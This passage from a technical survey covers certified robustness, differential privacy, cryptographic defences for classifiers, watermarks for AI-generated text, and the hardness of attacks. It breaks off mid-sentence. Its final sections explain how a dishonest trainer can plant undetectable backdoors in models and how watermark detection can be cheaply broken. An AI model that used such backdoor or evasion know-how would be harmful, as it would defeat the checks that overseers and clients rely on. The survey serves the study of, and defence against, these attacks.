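Sun and colleagues propose choosing σ separately for each image. This gives useful results at both small and large radii, but at radius 0.5 it achieves 45.3%, well below the result with the fixed σ of 0.25.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Some networks provide certificates without sampling, so an unlucky sample can't make them wrong. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a classifier's scores have this property and the highest score exceeds the second highest by m, no input change smaller than m/(L√2) in ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance can alter the result. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the certified radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes a single run of the network. Ordinary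 networks also have some L, but the easy way to bound it is to multiply the bounds for each layer, which usually gives a figure so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that each have L = 1.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Smoothing does better on this task. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at radius 1 in 2019, and a later smoothing method that Sun and colleagues used for comparison reached 52.4%. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports a further average gain of 5.3% over smoothing methods of that type, with much less computing per image.

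The usual alternative to a proof is to attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. The model's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, because a proof method may fail to certify some safe images and an attack may miss some adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, the highest accuracy under attack in a July 2026 survey, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), is 75.28%. A model from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved this against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under the same limit, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 35.84%. The best earlier result it lists is 40.39%, for a specialised network called SortNet. The second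 row compares Bunzel's best ℓ<sub>2</sub> result with the best one in Sun and colleagues' tests.

| CIFAR-10 task | Best accuracy under attack | Highest certified accuracy in these comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value changes by at most 8/255 | 75.3% | 40.4% |
| ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of at most 0.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% |

The two figures in the first row come from different models, so the 35-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of undiscovered attacks. Melis and colleagues measured both quantities on their own network, which kept 36.69% accuracy under attack. Its certified accuracy was so close to this that a better attack could lower the figure by less than one point. They had trained it with the help of a second network, which kept 41.99% under attack. Their verification software could not certify any of the first ten images they tried on the second network, with 1,000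 seconds for each. Complete verification is computationally hard in general, so a failed proof is little evidence of whether adversarial examples exist. The second network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack could be anywhere up to 41.99%.

Much of the gap therefore comes from building a model that can be certified. SortNet classifies only 54.84% of images correctly when nobody attacks it, compared with 93.6% for the model by Amini and colleagues and 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's survey. Choosing between the first two means weighing a guarantee for 40% of images against a model that is right far more often but has only been shown to resist the attacks people have tried.

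Changing the distance measure can also make a certificate much weaker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves it an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the best certified accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests was 8.8%.

### Differential privacy

According to Cohen and colleagues, the first proof for smoothing used inequalities from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. Differential privacy limits how much a change to one person's record can affect the probability of each output, and smoothing does the same for a small change to an image.

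A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each respondent secretly uses a random device that makes them answer truthfully with probability 73.1% and falsely with probability 26.9%. A "yes" is then 2.72 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer. Since 2.72 is e<sup>1</sup>, the survey has ε = 1. The organisers know the error rate, so they can still estimate the share of cheats in a large group.

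By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees the output multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. With ε = 1, that ratio is at most 2.72. An attacker who thought a particular respondent was 50% likely to be a cheat can therefore become at most 73% sure, and one who started at 1% can reach at most 2.7%.

More computing power does not help the attacker, because the output is at most 2.72 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, and no calculation on the output can increase that ratio. Outside knowledge affects the odds the attacker starts with, but not the limit on how far the output can shift them. The limit holds even for an attacker who already knows every record in the database except one.

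The guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, its readers learn something about every smoker they know, whether or not those smokers took part. Privacy loss also adds up across releases, so whoever publishes them has to track the total. Ten releases at ε = 1 could together multiply the odds by as much as e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the published figures less accurate.

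### Differential privacy against bounded attackers

*Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) traces a weaker version, computational differential privacy, to Beimel, Nissim and Omri in 2008, and further definitions to Mironov, Pandey, Reingold and Vadhan in 2009. One of these definitions keeps the factor e<sup>ε</sup> but applies it only to tests that an attacker can run in polynomial time. It also allows a small extra term that must shrink faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter grows.

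Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy patient count and an encrypted copy of its entire patient database, using a modern cipher and a random key that it then destroys. This can satisfy the computational definition if the cipher's hardness assumption is true. It fails the original definition completely, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and read the records.

A more realistic use is for several hospitals to exchange encrypted messages and produce a noisy total without showing one another their data. Researchers had proved by 2010 that the computational version allows much more than the original when two parties each hold part of the data. It was still an open question in 2023 whether the weaker guarantee, which depends on a hardness assumption, made any additional task possible when a single trusted organisation holds all the data. For many natural statistical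 tasks, it gave such an organisation no advantage.

### Rounding errors and predictable noise

The proofs for smoothing and differential privacy treat noise as a real number with unlimited digits. Computers round to a limited number of digits, and the set of rounded results that can occur depends slightly on the number to which the noise is added. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the textbook way of generating noise for differential privacy can therefore produce outputs that are possible with one database and impossible with its neighbour. A single such output can reveal which of the two databases is real, whatever the nominal ε. All four general-purpose systems then publicly available had the flaw.

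Certified robustness has the same weakness. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes simple ways to construct models that pass the standard certification procedure at chosen images even though adversarial examples lie close by. Because these models were built to cheat, they show that the standard procedure is unsound on a real computer, but not that ordinary certificates are often wrong. The paper also gives a corrected procedure that adds negligible overhead for image classification. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also attacks certificates through rounding errors. As a remedy it proposes interval arithmetic, in which the computer tracks an upper and a lower limit for every number. Its researchers knew of no certified system in actual use at the time.

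Noise can also fail because it is not random enough. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) showed that changing one bit in every 64 inside the random number generator can undermine randomised smoothing. This attacker can tamper with the system, which goes beyond the full knowledge that Kerckhoffs's principle grants. An attacker who can only predict the noise is also a threat, because in the tax survey they would know exactly which answers were false.

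Most software produces its noise with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long sequence of numbers. The guarantee then depends on a hardness assumption, because an unbounded attacker who knows enough about the data can try every possible seed of, say, 128 bits, find the one that fits the published results and subtract the noise. A one-time pad whose key comes from such a generator likewise becomes an ordinary short-key cipher. With a cryptographic generator and a secret 128-bit seed, the search is as infeasible as any other search for a 128-bit key. Many general-purpose generators lack this protection because their designers wanted speed and good statistics, and an attacker who sees enough of the output can work out the rest with little computation.

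## Proofs that computational hardness can protect a learning system

A pseudorandom generator adds a hardness assumption to a guarantee that would otherwise need none. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) gave the first proof that such an assumption can instead protect a classifier that has adversarial examples within the limit, as it protects a short-key cipher. The classifier they constructed works only on inputs that carry a digital signature.

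### The security game

Cryptographers often define security through a game, and call a system secure if no efficient attacker wins much more often than some baseline. Garg and colleagues' game has a challenger and an attacker who may change up to b bits of an input:

1. The challenger trains a classifier on random examples.
2. The challenger draws a new example, an input x with correct label y, and gives both to the attacker.
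3. The attacker may query the classifier and draw more examples from the same source, and then submits an input x′.

The attacker wins if x′ differs from x in at most b bits and the classifier gives x′ a wrong label. The classifier may also reject an input as suspicious. Rejecting an altered input counts as a success for the defender, but rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error, because otherwise a classifier could do perfectly by rejecting everything.

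A classifier is computationally robust with risk α if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. The attacker can always submit the original input unchanged, so α cannot be lower than the classifier's ordinary error rate.

### Signed inputs

The construction takes an ordinary classifier that attackers can fool and adds a signature to each input. In a signature scheme, whoever holds the secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. If the scheme's hardness assumption is true, an attacker with bounded computing power and no signing key cannot sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages.

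The simplest version would sign every input with the same key. The new classifier would reject any input without a valid signature and otherwise return the old classifier's label. Garg and colleagues objected that the learner would need the verification key as well as examples, which the usual definition of a learning problem does not allow, and that nobody without the signing key could generate new examples.

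They therefore create a new pair of keys for every input and attach the verification key to the input. An attacker could create another pair, sign an altered image with it and swap the attached key. To prevent this, they store the verification key in an error-correcting code, a longer encoding from which a decoder can recover the key even if some bits change. An attacker can then change the key that the classifier reads only by changing more bits than the code can correct.

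This classifier satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. It contains no secrets, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing all its parameters. The only secret is the signing key, which the signer uses for one input and can then delete.

### A worked example

Suppose the input is a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 bits, and the attacker may change up to 600 bits. As in Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, the signature has 512 bits, the verification key has 256, and the scheme has about 128 bits of security. Encoding the key in under 4,000 bits is enough for it to survive 600 flips. Suppose also that the old classifier misclassifies 5% of unaltered images, and that flipping 88 well-chosen pixels fools it on 90%.

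A bounded attacker may easily find those 88 pixels, but if the attacker keeps the old signature, it does not match the altered image and the classifier rejects the input. Making the classifier read a different verification key takes at least 601 flips, one more than the limit. Forging a signature for the altered image under the original key takes about 2<sup>128</sup> operations, which is infeasible. The attacker can therefore succeed only on the 5% of images that the classifier already gets wrong.

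An unbounded attacker can try all 2<sup>512</sup> possible signatures until one passes the check. Replacing the signature changes at most 512 bits, so with the 88 pixels the attacker makes at most 600 changes. The classifier accepts the forgery and mislabels the image, so this attacker wins on at least 90% of images. The signature must be short for this to work, because even an unbounded attacker might not be able to replace a signature many thousands of bits long within the limit.

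The general proof shows how to turn any successful attacker into a forger. Suppose an efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than the old classifier errs. In the extra wins, the attacker must have submitted a new image with a valid signature under the original key, which is a forgery. If nobody can forge signatures efficiently, no such attacker exists. The proof therefore covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which no experiment can do. The defence also has a security parameter, because making the key and signature slightly longer makes forgery many times harder.

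### A classifier that cannot reject

Some classifiers must always give an answer. A car that reads traffic signs, for instance, must act even when a sign looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues give another construction for this case, with only two labels. Inputs labelled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 carry copies of an invalid one. Error-correcting codes protect both the message and the verification key. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

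With 1,000 copies of the signature and a limit of 600 changed bits, at least 400 copies remain valid, so the classifier still outputs 1 for an input labelled 1. Changing its output from 0 to 1 takes only one valid signature, but an attacker with bounded computing power cannot forge one. An unbounded attacker can, and can therefore cause an error on every input labelled 0. Half of the inputs have that label, so the classifier becomes no better than random guessing.

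Unlike the version with rejection, this one cannot be added to an existing classifier. It shows that a reject option is not essential in principle, but it does not help with real traffic signs because its task consists of checking signatures.

### The converse theorem

Garg and colleagues also proved that a gap of this kind cannot exist without computationally hard problems. Suppose that efficient attackers beat a classifier with probability at most α and unbounded attackers with probability at least β, where β is noticeably larger. Suppose also that someone can efficiently generate examples and check whether two inputs are within the permitted distance. Then one can efficiently generate puzzles that almost always have solutions, but that any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of solving.

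Each puzzle starts with a randomly drawn example (x, y), and the task is to find an input x′ within the limit that the classifier labels wrongly. Checking an answer is easy, so a standard method can turn the puzzle into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when an adversarial example exists. If α is 1% and β is 40%, at least 40% of these formulas have solutions, but no efficient algorithm solves more than 1% of all the formulas.

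Combining many formulas into one puzzle widens the gap between how often solutions exist and how often they can be found. Suppose the puzzle contains 1,000 formulas and requires solutions to at least 205. About 400 or more of the formulas have solutions, so the puzzle is almost always solvable, but someone working on each formula separately would expect to solve only about 10. The full proof also covers algorithms that attack the formulas together, and combining puzzles again makes their chance of success negligible.

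The result implies something stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. That conjecture requires only that certain problems have some hard instances, whereas these puzzles are hard on average. Proving a gap of this kind without a hardness assumption would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Garg and colleagues left open whether such a gap would also provide one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most of cryptography depends on.

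### Why ordinary images are different

Natural images do not have digital signatures, so a classifier that receives only the pixels has no signature to check, and an attacker can alter the image without forging one. Garg and colleagues list robustness for natural problems such as image classification as an open question.

Adding signatures to real photographs would give only partial protection. In the construction, anyone can create keys and sign an image, so an attacker can submit any picture with a valid signature. The guarantee covers only small changes to an input that someone else has signed. A camera maker could use a fixed key instead, but an attacker could still put a misleading sticker on a road sign, and the camera would sign the resulting photograph. The signature check also rejects harmless changes, such as a single pixel corrupted in transmission.

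A designer who can attach data to every input may not need a hardness assumption. In the example, adding about 9,000 bits of a standard error-correcting code would let the classifier recover the original image after any 600 flips, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The construction is useful as a proof that hardness can help a classifier, but it is not a practical defence.

### When inputs have independent parts

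Two of the same researchers had already found a large class of problems in which computational hardness does not help the defender. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied product distributions, in which each coordinate of an input is drawn independently of the others, as in a string of fair coin tosses. They measured distance by the number of changed coordinates and proved that a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples for any classifier with a non-trivial error rate.

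Their attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, the attacker estimates how likely the classifier is to err if the remaining coordinates are random. If some value would raise that probability substantially, the attacker chooses it. If the existing value would lower the probability, the attacker replaces it with one that does not. Otherwise the coordinate stays as it is. Starting from an error rate μ, this reaches an error rate of at least ρ after an average of at most

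(2/μ) × √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes, where n is the number of coordinates. For a million coordinates and a classifier that errs 10% of the time, raising the error rate to 99% takes about 46,000 changes, or 4.6% of the input. For 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the formula also gives about 46,000. That is more than the number of coordinates, so the theorem gives no useful limit there.

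This theorem does not contradict the later construction, because it assumes that the input's coordinates are independent, and a signature depends on the rest of the input. The theorem does not apply to photographs either, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. The two results also define success differently. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the altered input's correct label, which may differ from the original input's label. The definitions usually agree for small changes to natural images.

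A version of the attack on training data applies to photographs, because it requires the training examples to be independent of each other, but not the pixels. If a learner has a constant chance of misclassifying a chosen image, an attacker can raise that chance close to certainty by replacing about √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones. To decide which examples to replace, however, the attacker needs new estimates of this chance for every example, and each estimate involves retraining the model on random continuations of the data. For a large network this would take far too much computation, even though the number of steps is polynomial.

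### Detecting an attack and classifying it correctly

Many proposed defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if running time is ignored, a detector robust to changes of size ε can be converted into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, and vice versa.

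The classifier runs the detector on the input and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search must succeed, because the unaltered original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input, so it is at most ε from the original. The detector is robust over that distance, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

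Nobody could run this search on a real neural network, but the result can be used to check claims about detectors. One published detector for CIFAR-10 claimed 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of 2.9. That would imply that an inefficient classifier could reach 75% at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the robustness claimed for 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

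Such a claim could still be true if unlimited running time makes robust classification much easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. The reduction keeps the amount of training data the same, so it rules out data as an explanation.

Tramèr's reduction does not apply to a detector that is robust only against attackers with bounded computing power, as in the signed-input example. In that example, the classifier would search within 300 bits of an altered input for one with a valid signature. With unlimited computing power, it could find forgeries as well as the original, and might return a forgery's label. The proof therefore leaves open whether some problems have an efficient detector that stops every efficient attacker but no efficient classifier that does so. An efficient version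 of the reduction would settle this, but Tramèr thinks his approach is unlikely to lead to one.

### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation in a game where the attacker receives the trained model and sends back a batch of inputs. If the model would get too much of the batch wrong, a detecting defender must flag it, while a mitigating defender may flag it or supply correct answers. All parties run in polynomial time, and the defender may keep some information from training secret.

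For classification, they proved that a defence that produces correct labels exists exactly when a defence that detects attacks does, and that either can be efficiently converted into the other. Each input has one correct label, so a defender who can produce correct labels can compare them with the model's and flag the batch if too many differ. Conversely, a defender who can detect attacks can return the model's answers whenever it raises no flag. Unlike Tramèr's reduction, this conversion needs no limit on how far the attacker changes an input.

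The comparison fails for generative tasks, where many answers can be correct. Two good summaries of the same article will differ, so a difference does not indicate an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation works but detection is impossible under cryptographic assumptions.

Each question in this task has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to a level-k question is itself a question at least √k levels higher. Each question includes a short proof that its maker had access to enough signatures for its level. The signatures come from training examples, so making harder questions requires more data. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted in a way that lets a model compute an encrypted answer without decrypting the question.

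Suppose a model has learned from 10,000 examples and can answer questions up to about level 10,000. The attacker asks an easy question and feeds each answer back as the next question. After about 200 rounds, the attacker has a question slightly too hard for the model, at about level 10,100 at most, and encrypts it. No efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary encrypted question, even if the detector has far more data than the model had.

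A mitigating defender does not need to tell attack questions from ordinary ones. It draws a few hundred new examples, enough to improve its model to answer every question up to the highest level the attacker can reach, and uses the improved model for all questions. Hardness assumptions help both the attacker and the defender. Encryption hides the attack from the detector, while the difficulty of forging signatures stops the attacker from making harder questions.

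The task is artificial, and the main resource in the proof is training examples, not GPU time. The proof shows that some undetectable attacks can still be stopped, but not that this holds for jailbreaks of real language models.

### Watermarks from pseudorandom codes

Watermarks that identify AI-generated content are one use of hardness assumptions that researchers have tested on real generative models. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) introduced pseudorandom codes to make a watermark that would not reduce the quality of the output and would survive some changes to it. Pseudorandom codes are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to any computationally bounded attacker without the key.

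A language model uses random numbers to make choices as it writes. The watermarking scheme replaces them with a codeword, so that each bit of the text tends to agree with the corresponding bit of the codeword. The detector treats the text as a damaged copy of the codeword. Its secret key is a list of small sets of positions, chosen so that the bits in each set add up to an even number in every codeword. A random string passes about half of these checks. If each set has five positions and 20% of the text's bits differ from the codeword, a watermarked text passes about 53.9%. With 10,000 independent checks, that difference is nearly eight standard deviations, so chance would almost never produce it.

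Christ and Gunn call the watermark undetectable if no polynomial-time test without the key can distinguish watermarked output from ordinary output, however many samples it uses. Undetectability is also a strong guarantee of quality, because any efficient way to measure a drop in quality would serve as such a test. The guarantee depends on a hardness assumption called learning parity with noise, under which noisy codewords from a random linear code look random. One version needs a further assumption. A reviewer found that this assumption was false for the original parameters, so Christ and Gunn changed them. An attacker with unlimited computing power could detect the watermark by searching for the secret sets of positions.

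*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that pseudorandom codes are also necessary, because any undetectable watermark that survives a given kind of damage must provide one.

A watermark's resistance to removal is separate from how well it is hidden, and depends on how many errors its code can correct. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) shows that pseudorandomness can help hide a watermark but cannot raise the limit on how much tampering the code can withstand. Christ and Gunn proved that their watermark survives random substitutions and deletions in sufficiently unpredictable text, which is a weaker guarantee than surviving changes that an attacker chooses.

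In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) construct a watermark that is undetectable only to attackers with bounded computing power, and only if a new conjecture is true. Its robustness depends on neither condition. The watermark survives a limited fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an attacker with unlimited computing power chooses them with full knowledge of the key. A company could therefore publish the key to let anyone check for the watermark, and edits within that limit still could not remove it. The limit is small when the text is predictable. Halving the randomness per token reduces it by a factor of roughly 128.

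No watermark can resist every attempt at removal, because an attacker who can produce an equally good response without the watermark can use that instead. Christ and colleagues cite a formal version of this result, which assumes that the attacker can turn any response into a random one of the same quality. A proof of robustness therefore has to limit what the attacker may change, as a certificate for an image classifier does.

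In practice, even the cryptographic part can be much weaker than a cipher. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much computation an attack on Christ and Gunn's codes would take at realistic sizes. For some settings, an attacker could detect the watermark with about 2<sup>22</sup> operations, which a GPU can do in a fraction of a second. For an image watermark built on the same codes, they put security against detection below 46 bits, or about 12 minutes on one GPU at 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. Better parameters would make detection harder, but a language model's limited output length also restricts security against removal. They calculated that 128-bit security against removal would need a codeword of more than 16 million symbols, and they put the longest output of current language models at about 33,000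 tokens.

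## Proofs that computational hardness can favour the attacker

Finding adversarial examples is NP-hard in general, but this does not show that neural networks are protected in the way that the difficulty of finding a key protects a cipher. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Does this image have an adversarial example within the limit?" is such a question, because checking a candidate takes one run of the classifier. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but a method that fails only on a few contrived instances can still solve every instance that anyone meets in practice.

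NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but security needs average-case hardness, meaning that nearly every instance generated by a specified random procedure is hard. Even if a lock factory proved that no single technique opens every lock it can make, a burglar could still have a technique that opens 999 in 1,000. A cipher's users choose their keys at random, so nearly all keys have to be hard to find.

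### Attacking a network and training a robust one

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that attacks are NP-hard for classifiers built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof uses a standard NP-hard problem, deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. They turn the formula into a ReLU classifier that has an adversarial example exactly when such a setting exists. An attack that was fast on every ReLU classifier would therefore solve this problem quickly for every formula.

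Training a robust classifier is harder still. An attacker has to decide whether some altered image fools a given network, while a trainer has to decide whether some set of parameters exists such that no altered image fools the network, which puts one search inside another. Questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>. By a standard conjecture, even a machine that answered every NP question instantly could not solve the hardest of them efficiently. Marro and Lombardi proved that robust training is complete for this class, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. This holds even when the network has to be robust on only one image.

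They suggest that this explains why researchers keep breaking new defences. They argue partly by analogy: nested logical formulas are much harder for software to solve in practice than ordinary ones, and they conjecture that the same holds for networks. Computational hardness can't be the whole explanation, because many defences, such as those that only spoiled the gradient, failed for simpler reasons.

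The attacker faces the harder problem if the defender acts after the attacker. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack attacks every image the classifier receives and flags the image if the attack succeeds. Suppose it searches exactly, up to a distance of 8/255. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat by less than that and the label becomes "dog", Counter-Attack flags the altered picture, because the original lies within 8/255 of it and has a different label. An attacker who is allowed larger changes must find an image that the classifier mislabels and that has no differently labelled image within 8/255. Marro and Lombardi proved that this nested search is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-hard. The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every image, including unaltered ones.

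Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, find the same pattern for language models that may reveal a secret. They limit the length of prompts and outputs and, in the simplest case, assume a deterministic model. Deciding whether any prompt leaks the secret is then NP-complete. Finding a defence, defined as a modification of limited length that preserves a list of harmless answers and stops every leak, is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete.

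These classifications depend on how the designer poses the problem. If the designer chooses from a short list of candidate defences, the problem drops to the same level as checking that a single model never leaks. If the designer may add a trusted filter that replaces every leaking response with a safe one, the guarantee follows immediately, as long as the filter recognises every form of leak that matters.

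In Feng and Stiller's experiments, leaks were hard to find because few prompts triggered them, not because finding them was NP-hard. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set against each of 48 targets, a target being one secret in one version of a model. This complete search was easy enough to run, and it found leaks in thirty targets. A tester who picked 256 of the prompts at random would on average have missed every leak in 41% of those thirty.

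### Robust classifiers that nobody can learn

Some proofs concern typical inputs. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier has adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They proved that computation can be the obstacle by constructing tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one.

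One such proof uses a classification task built from a pseudorandom generator. Every input has 257 bits. In class 0, the first bit is 0 and the other 256 come from the generator, run on a random 128-bit seed. In class 1, the first bit is 1 and the rest are truly random. A learner gets perfect accuracy by reading the first bit. An attacker who may change ten bits can set the first bit to 0 on every input. The classifier must then tell the generator's output from random bits, and if the generator's hardness assumption is true, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing.

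With unlimited computing power, a classifier can solve the task by listing all 2<sup>128</sup> possible outputs of the generator and answering 0 whenever the input is within 10 changes of one of them. It can err only if a random string from class 1 lies within 20 changes of some output, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

Bubeck and colleagues wanted a robust classifier that also runs fast, so they used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder recognise the generator's outputs. The training examples don't reveal the trapdoor, so the learner can't use it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the trapdoor recognises only exact outputs, so the classifier has to undo the attacker's changes by trying every combination. For ten changes to 256 bits, there are about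 2<sup>58</sup> combinations. They fixed this with error-correcting codes. Their classifier runs fast and tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, and the proof that nobody can learn it assumes only that one-way functions exist.

Bubeck and colleagues gave a second task whose hardness proof needs no cryptographic assumption but rules out only algorithms that learn from averages over the data instead of from individual examples. Most known learning algorithms work this way, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training a neural network.

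They also argued against the second explanation, lack of data. Under a standard assumption about the data, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. But for data that a neural network could generate, their bound on the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in that network, and for photographs it could exceed the size of any available collection. So the theorem is compatible with Tramèr's view that robust classifiers today are limited more by data than by computing power.

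Degwekar and colleagues doubt that such tasks are likely to occur naturally, because they also proved a converse. Any task with an efficient robust classifier that nobody can efficiently learn would provide one-way functions, and so secret-key encryption. If the task also had certain natural properties, it would provide a weak form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. They call this a win-win result, since people get either a robust classifier or new cryptography. They would be very surprised if sorting photographs produced public-key encryption, and they offer the optimistic reading that if a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to learn it.

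The converse applies only to a strict kind of hardness, in which one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. If a different attack defeated each learning method for photographs, robust learning might be infeasible in practice without its hardness yielding any cryptography.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer has more power than an attacker who can only alter inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval. A mechanism hidden in the classifier to make this possible is called a backdoor.

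Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a backdoor using two algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a classifier together with a secret backdoor key. The second takes any input and the key and returns a nearby input that the classifier labels the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. They proved that undetectable backdoors exist for two kinds of tester.

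| What the tester can see | Models covered | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All parameters and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All parameters and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a group of mutually linked points hidden in a random network is hard |

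The result for query-only testers relies on digital signatures, which Garg and colleagues had used to protect inputs. In the other two cases, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who checked only the code and data would find nothing wrong. To guard against this, the client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify that they were random. The attacker's backdoor satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because its only secret is the key.

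Undetectable backdoors limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose some training method always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. A trainer with an undetectable backdoor for that method could deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. An efficient test that approved the honest classifier and rejected the backdoored one would distinguish the two, which the definition of undetectability rules out. Smoothing partly avoids this limit because it changes the classifier instead of testing it. It works only if the defender adds enough noise to cover the largest change the backdoor needs, and a trainer who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

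A proof that a backdoor is undetectable does not show that it gives the key's owner an advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a flaw that Christ and Gunn pointed out in the lattice-based construction of 2022. An outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, although the tester still cannot detect the backdoor.

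Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input from n numbers to m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor's key lets its owner find pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently, and the owner's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

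Even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly tell whether a trainer planted this backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too. That tester could still find the pairs by exhaustive search, so a hardness assumption is needed to keep everyone but the trainer from using the weakness, though not to conceal the tampering. The concealment is weaker than cryptographers would like, because the bound on a tester's advantage shrinks only with the square root of m/n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compression by a factor of 100 gives a bound of about 10%.

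### Recognising a trigger and removing a backdoor

The impossibility results apply to a tester who examines a model and must decide whether it has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to look at one particular input while the model is running and decide whether it triggers a backdoor. Their game has four steps:

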